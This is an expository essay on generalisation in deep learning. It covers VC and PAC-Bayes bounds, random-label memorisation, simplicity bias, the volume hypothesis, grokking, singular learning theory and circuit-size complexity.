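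*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension of ReLU networks. For a network with W weights and L layers, the VC dimension is at most a constant times WL log W, and some networks reach a constant times WL log(W/L). Depth matters because a single weight can store many labels in its binary digits, and in the paper's construction the later layers read off the digit for a given input. Networks of threshold units can't do this, and their VC dimension is of order W log W at any depth.

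The number of weights is not always a good guide to the VC dimension. The functions that output 1 when sin(ax) is positive have one adjustable number, a, but their VC dimension is infinite because a fast enough wave can match any labels on suitably chosen points.

For most practical networks, the VC bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees only that the error is at most 100 per cent. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that this happens on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with as few as 72 units in the first layer. Each image has 784 pixels, so those units alone have about 56,000 weights, nearly as many as the 60,000 training images in MNIST.

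### Networks that memorise random labels

The VC bound covers every function a network can express, so it might simply be too pessimistic. Perhaps gradient descent only ever reaches a small and well-behaved subset of them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing the labels of the training photographs with random ones and training the same networks again. These are their results on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives ten per cent:

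| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

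Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer with the same training settings. On the larger ImageNet dataset, a network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

The generalisation gap of the Inception network was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. The network's size and architecture, the training method and the photographs were the same in both cases. A bound computed from these alone is therefore also the same in both cases, and it must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels, so it can't explain the gap of 14 with true labels.

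This rules out network size alone as the explanation, along with many other explanations, including low Rademacher complexity. Rademacher complexity is a more refined measure than VC dimension. It gives each example a random sign and asks how closely the best function in the class can match the signs on average. Zhang and colleagues note that their experiment comes close to measuring this quantity, and the result is near its maximum. The experiment also rules out the explanation that gradient descent can reach only a small set of functions, because training error on the random labels would then have been high.

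Memorising takes surprisingly few weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The first d weights project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide. Each of the n hidden units switches on just before one of the points and stays on for all later ones. We can therefore choose each unit's output weight to fit its point without changing the outputs for earlier points. For CIFAR-10 this is about 103,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the networks in the table.

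Another possible explanation is that engineers discourage memorising by other means. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, and random cropping gives the network a slightly different version of each photograph every time. Zhang and colleagues found that these help a little. The Inception network's test accuracy was 89.05 per cent with both and 85.75 per cent with neither. But the network still fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay.

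The remaining difference is in the labels. If the common-basis claim is right, the true labels come from a fairly simple function and the random ones do not. The random labels certainly do not, because it takes about 166,000 bits to write down 50,000 random labels from ten categories, and almost no such list has a much shorter description. A network that has memorised the list must contain at least that much information. The class of functions a network could learn is the same for both sets of labels, so we have to measure the function it has learned to find out whether a network trained on true labels contains much less information.

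Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, agree that the explanation must depend on the data, but look for it in the slopes that each example contributes during training. In one illustration, a linear model with six weights learns from four examples. Each example has a feature of its own, and all four share a sixth feature that also predicts the output. Gradient descent averages the slopes of the examples, so the weight of the shared feature grows four times as fast as the others. After training, the shared feature has a weight of 0.8 and each individual one has a weight of 0.2, and the model predicts −0.8 for a new example whose correct output is −1. Trained without the shared feature, the model still fits all four examples but predicts 0 for the new one. Chatterjee and Zielinski measured how well the slopes agree in several image networks and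 got very different values for real and random data. They do not need a measure of circuit size for their explanation, although a rule that relies on one shared feature is also simpler than one that treats each example separately.

### Double descent

According to classical statistics, as a model gets bigger, its test error first falls, because the model can capture more of the pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that the error often falls a second time, which is known as double descent. The error peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit all the training data, then declines, sometimes to below its earlier minimum.

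Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, go through the usual explanation for why a bigger network should do better. A larger class contains every function in the smaller one, so its simplest function that fits the data perfectly is at least as simple as the smaller class's. If training picks that function, a bigger network should do better. This explanation needs support for two claims, that training picks the simplest function and that doing so improves performance. There is also some dispute about the double descent curve itself. Alicia Curth and colleagues have argued that for several methods other than deep networks, the second descent disappears when one counts the effective number of parameters.

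Perfect fits also limit what any bound on the generalisation gap can establish. If ten per cent of labels are wrong at random in both the training and test data, even the best possible predictor disagrees with ten per cent of new labels. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so its gap is at least ten percentage points, however many examples it has seen. The network may still be close to the best possible predictor, but a bound on the gap could never show this.

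### Bounds for the trained network

The Occam bound treats all candidates alike, but it doesn't have to. Before seeing the data, give each candidate h a share P(h), so that the shares add up to at most 1, and allow that candidate a failure probability of δP(h). The total failure probability is still at most δ, and a candidate that fits all m examples now has an error of at most

( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / m

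A natural choice is to halve the share for each extra bit in the description of h. The guarantee then depends on the description length of the learned function. With 50,000 examples, a perfect fit that takes 5,000 bits to describe has an error of at most seven per cent. For one that takes 166,000 bits, the formula gives 230 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Unlike the VC bound, this bound can give different values for true and random labels, and it allows an infinite list of candidates. Most newer bounds are variations on it that differ mainly in how they measure the trained network.

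Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the weights relative to the margin, the distance by which the outputs clear the threshold between categories. They need not depend on the number of weights. In one theorem Zhao presents, the absolute values of the weights going into each unit add up to at most A, and the complexity of the network grows like A^(L(L+1)) for L layers. With five layers, doubling A multiplies this factor by 2³⁰, or about a billion. Dziugaite and Roy tried the best norm-based bounds of the time on ReLU networks trained with real data and found them vacuous. Jacot still calls such bounds very loose in practice and says it is unclear why.

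PAC-Bayes bounds measure how precisely one has to set the weights. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a network that draws its weights at random each time it makes a prediction. A distribution P, fixed before training, describes the weights before the data come in, and a distribution Q describes them afterwards. If ê is the average training error under Q and e is the average true error, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

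kl(ê ‖ e) ≤ ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(m/δ) ) / (m − 1)

The left side measures the distance between two error rates and equals −ln(1 − e) when the training error is zero. KL(Q ‖ P) measures how far Q has moved from P, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose P for one weight is a bell curve of width 1, and Q is a narrower curve of width s with the same centre. The KL divergence of Q from P for that weight is (s² − 1)/2 − ln s nats. If the weight must be accurate to about a thousandth, this is 6.4 nats, but if it can vary with a width of 0.5, it is only 0.3. To guarantee an error of at most 20 per cent from 60,000 examples, even with no training errors, the total divergence over all weights must stay below about 13,400 nats. In a network with a million weights, that is an average of 0.013 nats per weight, so a typical weight must be able to vary with a width almost 90 per cent of P's.

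Dziugaite and Roy found networks that came close to this. They started from weights found by stochastic gradient descent on a two-class version of MNIST, then adjusted the centre and width of Q to make the bound as small as possible. For networks of several designs, the resulting upper bounds on the error were 16 to 22 per cent. The error on held-out images was about three per cent, so the bounds were five to seven times too high, but still non-vacuous. The guarantee covers only the noisy network, though, and Dziugaite and Roy leave open whether stochastic gradient descent always ends up in regions this tolerant of noise.

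Compression bounds measure the length of the trained network's description directly, after rounding or discarding weights. For language models, it was hard to decide what to count as an example, because words within a document are not independent of one another. Early bounds therefore treated each document as one example, but a language model has hundreds of times more weights than its training data has documents. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a non-vacuous bound of this kind required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruined its performance.

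Finzi and colleagues count tokens instead, the words and word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. They consider a model with 20 training tokens per weight, about the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing, and round each weight to three bits. The description then takes about a tenth of a nat per token. Their bound multiplies this by the loss of a random guess, about 11 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Adding smaller terms for the rounding and for variation in the loss, they calculate that the typical generalisation gap is at most 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound on the loss is about 3.8 nats. They predict that the gap narrows as models grow, because rounding harms larger models less and their loss varies less from token to token.

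This guarantee covers only how well the model would do if someone redrew each next token in the training text while keeping the text before it, not how well it would do on new documents. It also gives little support to the common-basis claim, because this kind of generalisation requires no assumption about the circuit size of the target. The main term is just the number of weights times three bits, divided by the number of tokens. Counting weights works here because there are 20 times more tokens than weights, whereas the image networks of Zhang and colleagues had at least 24 times more weights than photographs.

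*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the weight count with the number of features from a fixed dictionary that are active inside the model. About ten thousand features are active, compared with about a billion weights. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, is 14.84 bits per token, just below the 15.62 bits of random guessing. With 32,000 samples it is 20.11 bits, which is vacuous. For Gemma-2B, a larger Google model, the bound is non-vacuous with either number of samples. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers a form of training in which a program can check the model's answers.

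The following table shows the gap between guarantees and measured results. The figures from Finzi and colleagues have been converted from nats to bits.

| Bound | Random guessing | Guaranteed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, two-class MNIST | about 50% error | 16–22% error | about 3% error |
| Finzi and colleagues, typical language model | 15.6 bits | about 5.5 bits | about 2.9 bits (training loss) |
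| *Sparse Semantic Dimension*, GPT-2 Small | 15.62 bits | 14.84 bits | 7.37 bits |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension*, Gemma-2B | 17.97 bits | 13.60 bits | 6.43 bits |

The guaranteed advantage over guessing is less than a tenth of the actual advantage for GPT-2 Small and a little over a third for Gemma-2B.

### Does simplicity do the work?

Sterkenburg and colleagues, who are philosophers, think it is a mistake to read these bounds as a mathematical proof of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. They argue that classical theory ties good generalisation to having a small class of functions, whether or not the functions in it are simple.

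Suppose someone writes down 1,000 random tables of outputs for 20-bit inputs before seeing any data. These functions are almost certainly about as complicated as functions of 20 bits can be. Yet if the target is one of them, 200 examples are enough, by the Occam bound, to find a function with at most five per cent error. The proof uses only the fact that the list is short and was fixed in advance, so simplicity matters only because there are few simple functions.

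The second objection is that description length depends on the language. Any function, however convoluted, has a very short program in a language with a built-in instruction that outputs it. The usual reply is that the shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but that length can matter. A translator of 100,000 bits adds 140 percentage points to the error bound with 50,000 examples, though less than a tenth of a point with 100 million. Circuit size also depends on the choice of gates. The parity of k bits takes k − 1 gates if "exactly one of two" is a gate, but the circuit built earlier from AND, OR and NOT has 4(k − 1).

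The choice of language also matters in practice. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives bounds for the instructions given to a language model whose weights stay fixed. If all prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 get equal shares, each takes 216 nats to encode, and with 100 examples the bound on the gap is vacuous. If a language model sets the shares instead, a prompt in ordinary English might take about 3 nats per token. The same prompt for the same task would then take 60 nats, and the bound on the gap would fall to 56 percentage points.

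This objection has limits. No language can give short descriptions to more than a few functions, since there are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits. The language also has to be fixed before the data arrive, so nobody can tailor it to the answer. If a trained network fits the data and has a short description in a language chosen beforehand, the guarantee holds without assuming that the world is simple. So I would not go as far as Sterkenburg and colleagues, who write that no theorem connects the simplicity of individual functions to generalisation, because the weighted Occam bound does connect them once the language is fixed.

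They reply that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen language. This is correct, and is the more important point. Random labels show that there may be no short description that fits the data. When there is one, the bound guarantees generalisation but does not explain why the short description exists.

Defenders of simplicity have explained the success of neural networks in several ways. Andrew Gordon Wilson, and Chris Mingard and colleagues, argue that the networks are biased towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. This would explain why a network learns one function that fits the training data perfectly rather than another, but not why that function predicts well. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who derived compression bounds for image classifiers, appeal to the large amount of structure in real data. One could go further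 and say that the world itself is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the success of machine learning may be evidence for a simple world, but that a simple world can't then explain that success without independent support.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also discuss narrower claims, without endorsing any of them. One is that the way people collect, sort and label data may make simple patterns easier to find. Another, from Robert Batterman and James Woodward, is that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Sterkenburg and colleagues see explanations that hold only in one domain as something of a retreat from a general principle of simplicity. Such explanations can fail in other domains, which at least makes them testable. For example, Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to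 ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

The common-basis claim still needs premise 1, that practical targets have small circuits. We lack independent evidence that the circuits are small, and premise 3 can't make up for this because it only converts a circuit size into a number of examples.

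## Whether training prefers simple functions

Premise 3 helps only if something steers networks towards small circuits. Premise 4 is that training does this by favouring simpler functions among those that fit the data.

A bias towards simple functions could come from the network itself. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and if simple functions have more settings than complicated ones, even random weights will usually give a simple function. The bias could also come from gradient descent, which might favour simple functions even if few settings compute them. Or engineers could be adding it through explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

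### Drawing networks at random

One way to study the network by itself is to leave it untrained. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), using a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one output bit. Seven bits have 128 possible values, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can express almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion random sets of weights and counted how often each function came up.

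Some functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws, although a repeat would have been extremely unlikely if all functions were equally likely. The rth most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), which is about 1.1 per cent for the most common function and one in 89,000 for the thousandth. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made little difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues extend the formula to the rarest functions and estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can only reveal about the first ten of these orders.

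They measured complexity with the Lempel-Ziv method from data compression, which reads through the 128-bit string and counts the new patterns. The count, used as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, is low for a string that repeats 01 throughout and high for a random string. Every high-probability function had low complexity.

Part of this result would hold for almost any device that turns random settings into outputs. Let P(f) be the probability of a function f. At most 1/P(f) functions can be at least as likely as f, because probabilities add up to 1. Anyone who knows the network's design can therefore identify f by its rank, which takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. For a function with a probability of one in a million, that is 20 bits, plus a fixed number for the design. Conversely, a function whose shortest description has K(f) bits can have a probability of at most about 2^(−K(f)), up to a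 constant factor. With an approximate measure of complexity, the bound has two adjustable constants, a and b:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The bound alone does not prove a bias, since it would hold even if all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely. It also allows functions that are simple but rare. The experiment shows that the probabilities are very unequal, and the bound then implies that the common functions are simple.

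### How strong the bias has to be

A bias towards simple functions has to offset the much larger number of complex ones, since there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that the two effects nearly cancel in an ordinary network. The probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. A slightly weaker bias would favour complex functions. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would come up about 1,000 times as often as functions of complexity 20.

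Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias in a ten-layer network of tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped curve, by increasing the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8. Large weights make such a network chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complicated functions were more likely overall because there are so many of them.

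Next they trained networks with each standard deviation of starting weights on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training data, and a random choice among them does no better than guessing. On simple targets, networks with small starting weights made far fewer errors than those with large ones. They usually learned a function simpler than the target, while those with large starting weights usually learned a more complicated one. On very complex targets, both did badly. Larger starting weights also led to more errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

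Changing the bias changed the performance, which is good evidence that the bias helps to cause generalisation. However, larger starting weights also affect how gradient descent behaves. To separate the two effects, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results without gradient descent. They multiplied the probability that a random network has complexity K by (1 − ε)ᵐ, the chance that a function of that complexity with error rate ε fits m examples. They took ε from the functions with the lowest error rates at each level of complexity. The predictions closely matched the complexities of the trained networks for several targets and training set sizes.

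In ReLU networks, the bias towards simple functions hardly changes with the size of the weights. Damien Teney and colleagues, who also examined untrained networks, concluded that neural networks have no inherent bias towards simplicity. This bias depends on components such as ReLUs, and other designs can favour more complicated functions. The networks in common use may therefore favour simple functions because engineers kept the designs that worked.

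### Random networks that fit the data

One way to train a network is to draw random weights until one setting fits all the training data. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues called this "guess and check", and reported in 2022 that it generalised about as well as gradient descent on very small data sets. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more volume than those that don't. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues prove a version of it for targets that a small network can compute.

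In their theorem, a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels, and the learner draws a much wider "student" at random. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the same function as the teacher. Guess and check then takes about 1/p draws at most, because a student that matches the teacher fits any data the teacher has labelled. The draws do not depend on the data, so the procedure amounts to choosing from a list of about 1/p candidates fixed in advance. By the Occam bound, the number of examples needed for an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is

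N = ( ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / ε

To estimate p, we count the weights that must take particular values. Suppose the student has 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and one output, and the teacher has five hidden units. Five of the student's hidden units must match the teacher's, which fixes 500 incoming weights and five outgoing ones. The other 995 units must have outgoing weights of zero, so their 99,500 incoming weights can take any value. So only 1,500 of the 101,000 weights need particular values. If each weight has 16 possible values, p is at least 16^(−1,500), and about 83,000 examples are enough for an error of five per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Counting all the student's weights would give 5.6 million examples.

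The bias in this theorem comes entirely from redundancy. A function that needs few units leaves most weights free to vary, so many weight settings compute it. For real tasks, nobody knows how small the teacher could be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would explain the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet if a network with about 159,000 weights could produce the correct labels. Assuming that a small teacher exists is close to assuming premise 1, so the theorem helps only with targets that satisfy that premise.

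Guess and check is not a feasible way to train networks. In the example, it could take up to 16^1,500 draws, a number with more than 1,800 digits, and Chiang and colleagues could not use it on more than a few dozen training examples. But the theorem shows that gradient descent may not need a bias of its own for networks to generalise. With 100,000 examples in the same setting, for almost every training set, fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ of the students that fit it have an error above five per cent. Gradient descent would have to favour these rare students to generalise badly. The theorem does not address how gradient descent finds a fitting network so quickly.

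### Whether gradient descent resembles a random draw

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different starting weights and counted how often the copies arrived at each labelling of the test data. They compared these frequencies with the probability that a random network fitting the training data gives the same labelling. The frequencies and probabilities agreed well for several architectures, data sets and variants of gradient descent, so the researchers concluded that the bias comes mainly from the network. However, they estimated the probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

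Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew actual networks at random, which limited them to two categories and a few dozen images. With 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s, random networks that fit the data classified 82.8 per cent of new images correctly. Gradient descent achieved 83.6 per cent from the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, but 96.3 per cent from standard ones. Chiang and colleagues' starting weights were so large that the loss was tiny as soon as the network fitted the data. The slope of the loss then almost vanished, so training stopped while the boundary between the categories was still close to the examples.

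Peleg and Hein also found that widening the network improved the results of gradient descent but not those of random drawing, and they attribute the improvement to larger margins. A larger margin does not necessarily mean a smaller circuit, so the improvement may not reflect the kind of bias towards simplicity that the common-basis claim requires.

Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on larger training sets, where typical networks that fitted the data often did as well as trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Their program flipped a few weights at a time and estimated how common each combination of training and test accuracy was. It raised a combination's estimate at every visit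 and tended to reject moves towards combinations with higher estimates. Once it visited all combinations about equally often, the estimates were correct up to a common factor. This method can measure how common fitting networks are even when they are far too rare to find by guessing.

These results are for the smallest network, trained by gradient descent on all the training images at every step. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing instead of digits.

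| Data set | Training images | Test accuracy, typical random network that fits | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

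Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the network's own bias matters more as data accumulate. I think this is only partly right. The accuracy gap between gradient descent and the typical random network shrinks partly because both accuracies are approaching 100 per cent. On MNIST, the random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images, but 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio does fall, from 1.7 to 1.4. In a network with an extra layer, however, the accuracy gap itself grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 MNIST images.

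The theory is also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) study matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network built from a product of matrices. They prove that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and can do worse than gradient descent. They also prove that it generalises better with more layers, whereas in Peleg and Hein's experiments it generalised worse with more layers.

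### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic could memorise their training examples and then, much later, begin to get new examples right. They called this grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out how one such network, a small transformer (the architecture behind modern language models), adds numbers modulo 113, where the total wraps round to 0 after 112.

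The network trained on 30 per cent of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right, but did no better than chance on the rest. After thousands more steps on the same data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, even though the training loss had already been very low.

By then the network was adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, and 9 + 5 is indeed 2 modulo 12. The network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Its middle layers combine these values for the two inputs, a and b, according to the identities

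cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With a single k, wrong answers can score almost as high as the right one. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. If we add the scores for k = 5, the right answer's total is 2, its neighbours' totals are 0, and no wrong answer's total is more than 1. The network likewise adds the scores for several values of k. Nanda and colleagues found the sines and cosines in its weights, and confirmed that it uses this algorithm by removing parts of the computation and measuring the effect.

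Memorising the 3,831 training answers takes about 26,000 bits, because each is one of 113 numbers. The rule for modular addition can be written in one line. Both fit the training data, so a better fit can't explain why the network moved from memorising to using the rule.

The usual explanation is weight decay, which in effect adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. When the training loss is almost zero, its slope is too, so the penalty largely determines how the weights change. The trigonometric algorithm can achieve the same loss with smaller weights than a memorised table, so the weights drift towards it. According to Nanda and colleagues, the algorithm forms gradually while test accuracy is still poor, and accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the memorised answers. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, also notes that weight decay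 alone can cause generalisation after complete memorisation.

Grokking is mixed evidence for premise 4. Training ended at the simple function, but it reached the complicated one first and might have stayed there without weight decay. But weight decay can't be the general source of simplicity bias, because the image networks of Zhang and colleagues generalised fairly well without it. Other researchers have since produced grokking without weight decay, so weight decay isn't the only possible cause of grokking either.

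### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, provides a way to measure, without drawing whole networks at random, how much of weight space a solution takes up. For a weight setting where the loss is at a minimum, V(t) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most t higher. As t shrinks, V(t) shrinks roughly like t^λ, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings are almost as good.

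With one weight w and a loss of w², the loss is at most t when w lies between −√t and √t. This interval has length 2t^(1/2), so λ is ½. For a bowl with d weights, λ is d/2. But suppose a network has a spare unit with one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v, and the unit should contribute nothing to the output. The loss is then (uv)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The region of low loss is a cross instead of a disc, and its area shrinks as t^(1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, so λ is ½ instead of 1. For t = 0.0001 and weights between −1 and 1, the cross covers 5.6 per cent of the square, while the disc covers 0.008 per cent. Minima that are not bowl-shaped in this way are called degenerate or singular. Buzaglo and colleagues count the same kind of redundancy when they let the incoming weights of unused units take any value.

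The local learning coefficient, λ, also measures compressibility. Specifying a region that fills a fraction V of the available space takes log₂(1/V) bits, so describing the weights well enough to keep the loss within t of the minimum takes about λ log₂(1/t) bits. With a million weights and t = 1/60,000, that is about eight million bits for a bowl-shaped minimum, but only about 160,000 if λ is 10,000. In 2025, Einar Urdshals and colleagues found that estimates of λ for language models correlated closely with how much they could compress the models.

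Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner, which weights every setting by how well it explains the data, favours regions where

nL + λ ln n

is low. Here n is the number of examples and L is the lowest average loss in the region. Suppose one region has λ = 50, while another has λ = 100 but a loss that is 0.01 lower. With 10,000 examples, the learner favours the simpler region, because the better fit of the other is worth 100 and its extra complexity costs 460. With more than about 55,000 examples, it favours the more accurate one.

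So a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against complexity even without an explicit penalty. However, gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, and λ differs from circuit size because it depends on the architecture and the particular weights. Two weight settings that compute the same function can therefore have different values of λ.

Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani extended this idea to programs in 2025. They replaced the fixed instructions of a Turing machine with probabilities, so that the program can vary continuously and has a loss surface much like a network's. Ordinary programs are critical points of the loss, where the slope is zero, and the shape of the surface around each one reflects the program's internal structure. A Bayesian learner can therefore favour one program over another even if both compute the same function. This result is about Turing machines, so we cannot yet conclude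 that a trained network with a small λ has a small circuit.

### Which kind of simplicity

In their experiments on random networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv complexity, the length of the shortest Boolean expression for each function, and two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. All the measures correlated with probability and with one another, but they differed in which regularities they detected.

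These differences matter because the common-basis claim needs a bias towards small circuits. A circuit can reuse an intermediate result, whereas a Boolean expression must repeat it in full for each use. The parity of 1,000 bits takes fewer than 4,000 gates, but an expression for it in AND, OR and NOT must contain at least a million occurrences of its variables. Parity is also as sensitive as a function can be, since changing any one bit changes the output. A bias towards short expressions or low sensitivity would therefore count against parity, even though its circuit is small.

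It is also unclear how far the result for seven bits extends. Musat's preliminary analysis suggests that common ways of drawing random weights are unlikely to give each function a probability close to 2^(−K) when K is the function's true Kolmogorov complexity.

A bias towards simplicity can also favour the wrong function. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the rule "mostly green" may fit the labels and be simpler than a rule that recognises cows. This shortcut works on new photographs from the same source, so it does not contradict the Occam bound. It fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues for distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long been hard to solve. It proposes using a small network to detect shortcuts in a data set.

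Parity also limits how closely gradient descent can resemble random drawing. A ReLU network with k hidden units can compute the parity of k bits by adding them up and changing the slope of its output at each whole number. A narrow teacher therefore exists, so by the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, guess and check would learn parity from a moderate number of examples even where gradient descent fails, though it would take an astronomical amount of time.

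## Weight norm as a measure of circuit size and program length

In the grokking experiments, weight decay helped move a network from a memorised table to a short rule. But weight decay penalises large weights rather than complicated functions, so it can favour simple functions in general only if they need smaller weights than complicated ones. Jacot has proved a link of this kind between weights and circuit size, and Tiberiu Musat of ETH Zurich has proved one between weights and program length.

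### Why learners don't search for the smallest circuit directly

The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is to decide whether some circuit with at most s gates computes a function, given the complete table of the function's outputs and the number s. A learner sees only some rows of the table and looks for a small circuit that agrees with them. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) calls this version Partial-MCSP. It is at least as hard as MCSP, because a complete table is a special case of a partial one.

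To check a proposed circuit, one only has to count its gates and run it on every example. The problem is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Finding the circuit is much harder. Jacot counts up to (3T²)ᵀ circuits with T gates, which is about 6 × 10²⁴ for ten gates and 4 × 10⁶¹ for 20. Soviet researchers were already studying this as a typical brute-force search problem in the 1950s, and Jacot quotes Rahul Ilango, who wrote in a 2023 paper that no known algorithm does significantly better than brute force.

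Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm for the minimum circuit size problem is impossible. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Jackman (2026), in *XOR-SE in PTIME*, reports that as of March 2026 it was unknown whether the minimum circuit size problem is NP-complete. In his founding work on NP-completeness, Leonid Levin tried and failed to prove that it is. Ilango has since given strong evidence that it is, by proving a hardness result for circuits that can also look up the values of a random function. A fast algorithm would also be surprising because, as Murray and Williams (2017) point out in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*, it would rule out pseudorandom functions, on which the natural proofs barrier depends.

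The algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 don't obviously speed up the search for a circuit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives their running time for a formula with n variables as roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)). A formula that expresses the search for a circuit needs a variable for the output of every gate on every example. The number of variables is usually far larger than the number of bits needed to describe the circuit, so applying the new algorithms directly would take longer than trying every circuit.

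Finding the shortest program is even harder, because no algorithm can do it in general. The problem becomes computable if we limit the running time and ask whether a program of at most s bits can print a given string within t steps. This version is also in NP, and according to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, researchers believe it is intractable but do not know whether it is NP-complete.

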